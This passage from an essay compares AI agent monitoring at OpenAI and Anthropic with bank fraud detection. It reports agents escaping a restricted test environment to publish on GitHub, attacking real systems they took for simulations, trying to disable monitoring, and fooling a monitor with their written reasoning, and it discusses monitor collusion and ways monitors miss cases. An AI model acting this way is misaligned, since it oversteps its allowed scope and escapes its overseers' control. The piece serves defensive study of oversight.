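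OpenAI could check for misses more easily than most banks. A thousand moderate alerts in five months is about seven a day, which is perhaps an hour's reading for one person. The company could add a random sample of trajectories that scored just below the moderate level. Merrill Lynch's analyses showed that cases just below a threshold are a good place to look for misses.

### Pressure to cut false alarms

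The classifiers Anthropic normally uses to prevent people from hacking with Claude could have stopped the break-ins. When Anthropic ran them on the three incidents it had studied in depth, they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each and would have blocked all three. But the company leaves them off during security tests because they flag so much.

The decision to remove the classifiers was partly reasonable. A test of hacking ability requires the model to hack, and the classifiers reacted to the task instructions before the model had done anything. Because they triggered in every run, they couldn't identify the run that had gone wrong. The mistake was to remove them without adding a replacement that could distinguish a simulated target from a real one.

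Anthropic has now built a classifier that checks for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, which is expected because Anthropic built it in response to them.

OpenAI has faced the same pressure. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause an agent during a long session and ask the user to take a look. The first version was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often and says this did not weaken the protection. The company could test that claim by running the old settings silently in the background and reading some of the alerts that only the old settings produce.

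At Anthropic, automated checks flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. As a result, those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The Nationwide reviewer who cleared Customer A made the same mistake, although Anthropic's alerts were about training tasks rather than an agent's actions. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

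### Behaviour that the tests did not anticipate

A language model should handle unfamiliar events better than a decision tree because it can infer what an action means from context. Experience in 2026 offers some support for this, but it also shows how easily tests and safeguards built for older models can become inadequate for a new one.

OpenAI's July account describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so it could publish on GitHub. OpenAI's tests before internal release had missed this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

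It also found that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence produced a result nobody would have approved. Fraud teams have the same problem with structuring. The new monitor therefore follows the whole trajectory.

OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every process the agent was allowed to stop on its machine. This near miss can still be a useful warning, even though the damage might have been limited to that machine.

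Anthropic's tests had a similar gap. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has now added one and expects that other gaps remain.

Fraud models also have to deal with opponents who learn, and agents have sometimes tried to get around the checks on them.

### A monitor that can read the reasoning

A bank has to guess why a customer did something, but an agent usually writes out its reasoning as it works, and a monitor can read it. Anthropic's replays show that reading this reasoning can be both valuable and dangerous. The table compares a live classifier, which blocks risky actions in Anthropic's coding product, with a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

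| Model in the incident | Actions the live classifier would have blocked | Result of the later monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. But the research model's reasoning revealed the problem, so removing it would probably have hidden the incident.

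A company could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alert. This should have caught everything in these three incidents, but it would also raise more false alarms. The live classifier and the later monitor each catch a case that the other handles badly. The classifier's 7% may be due to its instructions to allow ordinary security exercises, which the research model's activity resembled. A bank's monitoring can overlook a check-cashing business's usual deposits for a similar reason.

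People can also believe a model's reasoning too readily. A fraud investigator wouldn't clear an account just because the customer had given a confident explanation. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should have been more careful about taking the models at their word.

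### Whether a model will report its own kind

When OpenAI published its March results, a reader objected that the company was using its latest model to monitor agents built on its latest models. If such a model ever started scheming, it might not report a copy of itself.

One of the OpenAI researchers behind the system agreed that this is a concern and that the company needs to measure it. He still considered the strongest models the best choice for now, because OpenAI checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models, and because the misbehaviour it mostly sees is an obsession with finishing the task or appearing to finish it.

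This is a fairly good answer for the misbehaviour OpenAI has found. An agent that cuts corners to finish a coding job has no apparent reason to seek a monitor's protection. The answer is weaker against scheming, because the evidence that scheming is absent comes largely from the monitors that might be protecting the agent. The older models help only if they have different weaknesses. If two monitors each miss 20% of serious cases, 4% will get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% will when they miss the same cases.

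Agents built on the same model can repeat one another's errors. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four runs mistook the same real company for the fictional target, and none stopped after recognising that the company's systems were real. Thousands of copies could make the same mistake in a week, whereas one thief's bad idea won't necessarily occur to other thieves. But because the errors repeat, a company that finds one case knows what to search for.

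The Mythos 5 incident suggests that what a monitor reads can matter more than which model it is. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the systems as real at only about 1% of its steps. The later monitor, which accepted the explanation that the systems were simulated, was a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. A copy of Mythos 5 that hadn't read the agent's running commentary would probably have been a better judge than a different model that had. This is evidence about honest error and only weak evidence about deliberate collusion.

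### When one miss matters more than the average

A bank that misses a few thousand ordinary frauds can add up the losses and decide whether to accept them. For AI agents, the average loss is a poor guide because nearly all trajectories do no harm and the main worry is the rare one that does a great deal of it. Such a trajectory is more like the £26 million payment than the £200 one.

As a hypothetical example of the earlier cost rule, if pausing an agent costs $100 of an engineer's time and the worst outcome would cost $10 million, the company should pause the agent whenever the chance of that outcome is above about 1 in 100,000. No monitor's scores are reliable for probabilities that low, so it makes more sense to stop certain actions regardless of the score, such as connecting to the internet from a sealed test or changing a monitor's settings. OpenAI has since updated the automated reviewer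 that its internal coding agents must use, so that it blocks attempts to disable monitoring.

Written instructions are a weaker safeguard. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it, immediately before a harmful step, which systems were in scope, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Timing also matters. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A monitor that waited for a session to end and then took 30 minutes would have been far too late, although a 30-minute delay is prompt for transaction monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring for customers runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo completed actions.

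Blocking an action before it runs avoids this, but it means deciding on less evidence, as card-fraud scoring does. Pausing is a compromise that does little harm to most coding jobs, so it makes sense for OpenAI to tell staff to pause an activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. But this rule applies only to the highest-priority alerts, and neither of the October cases was rated that high.
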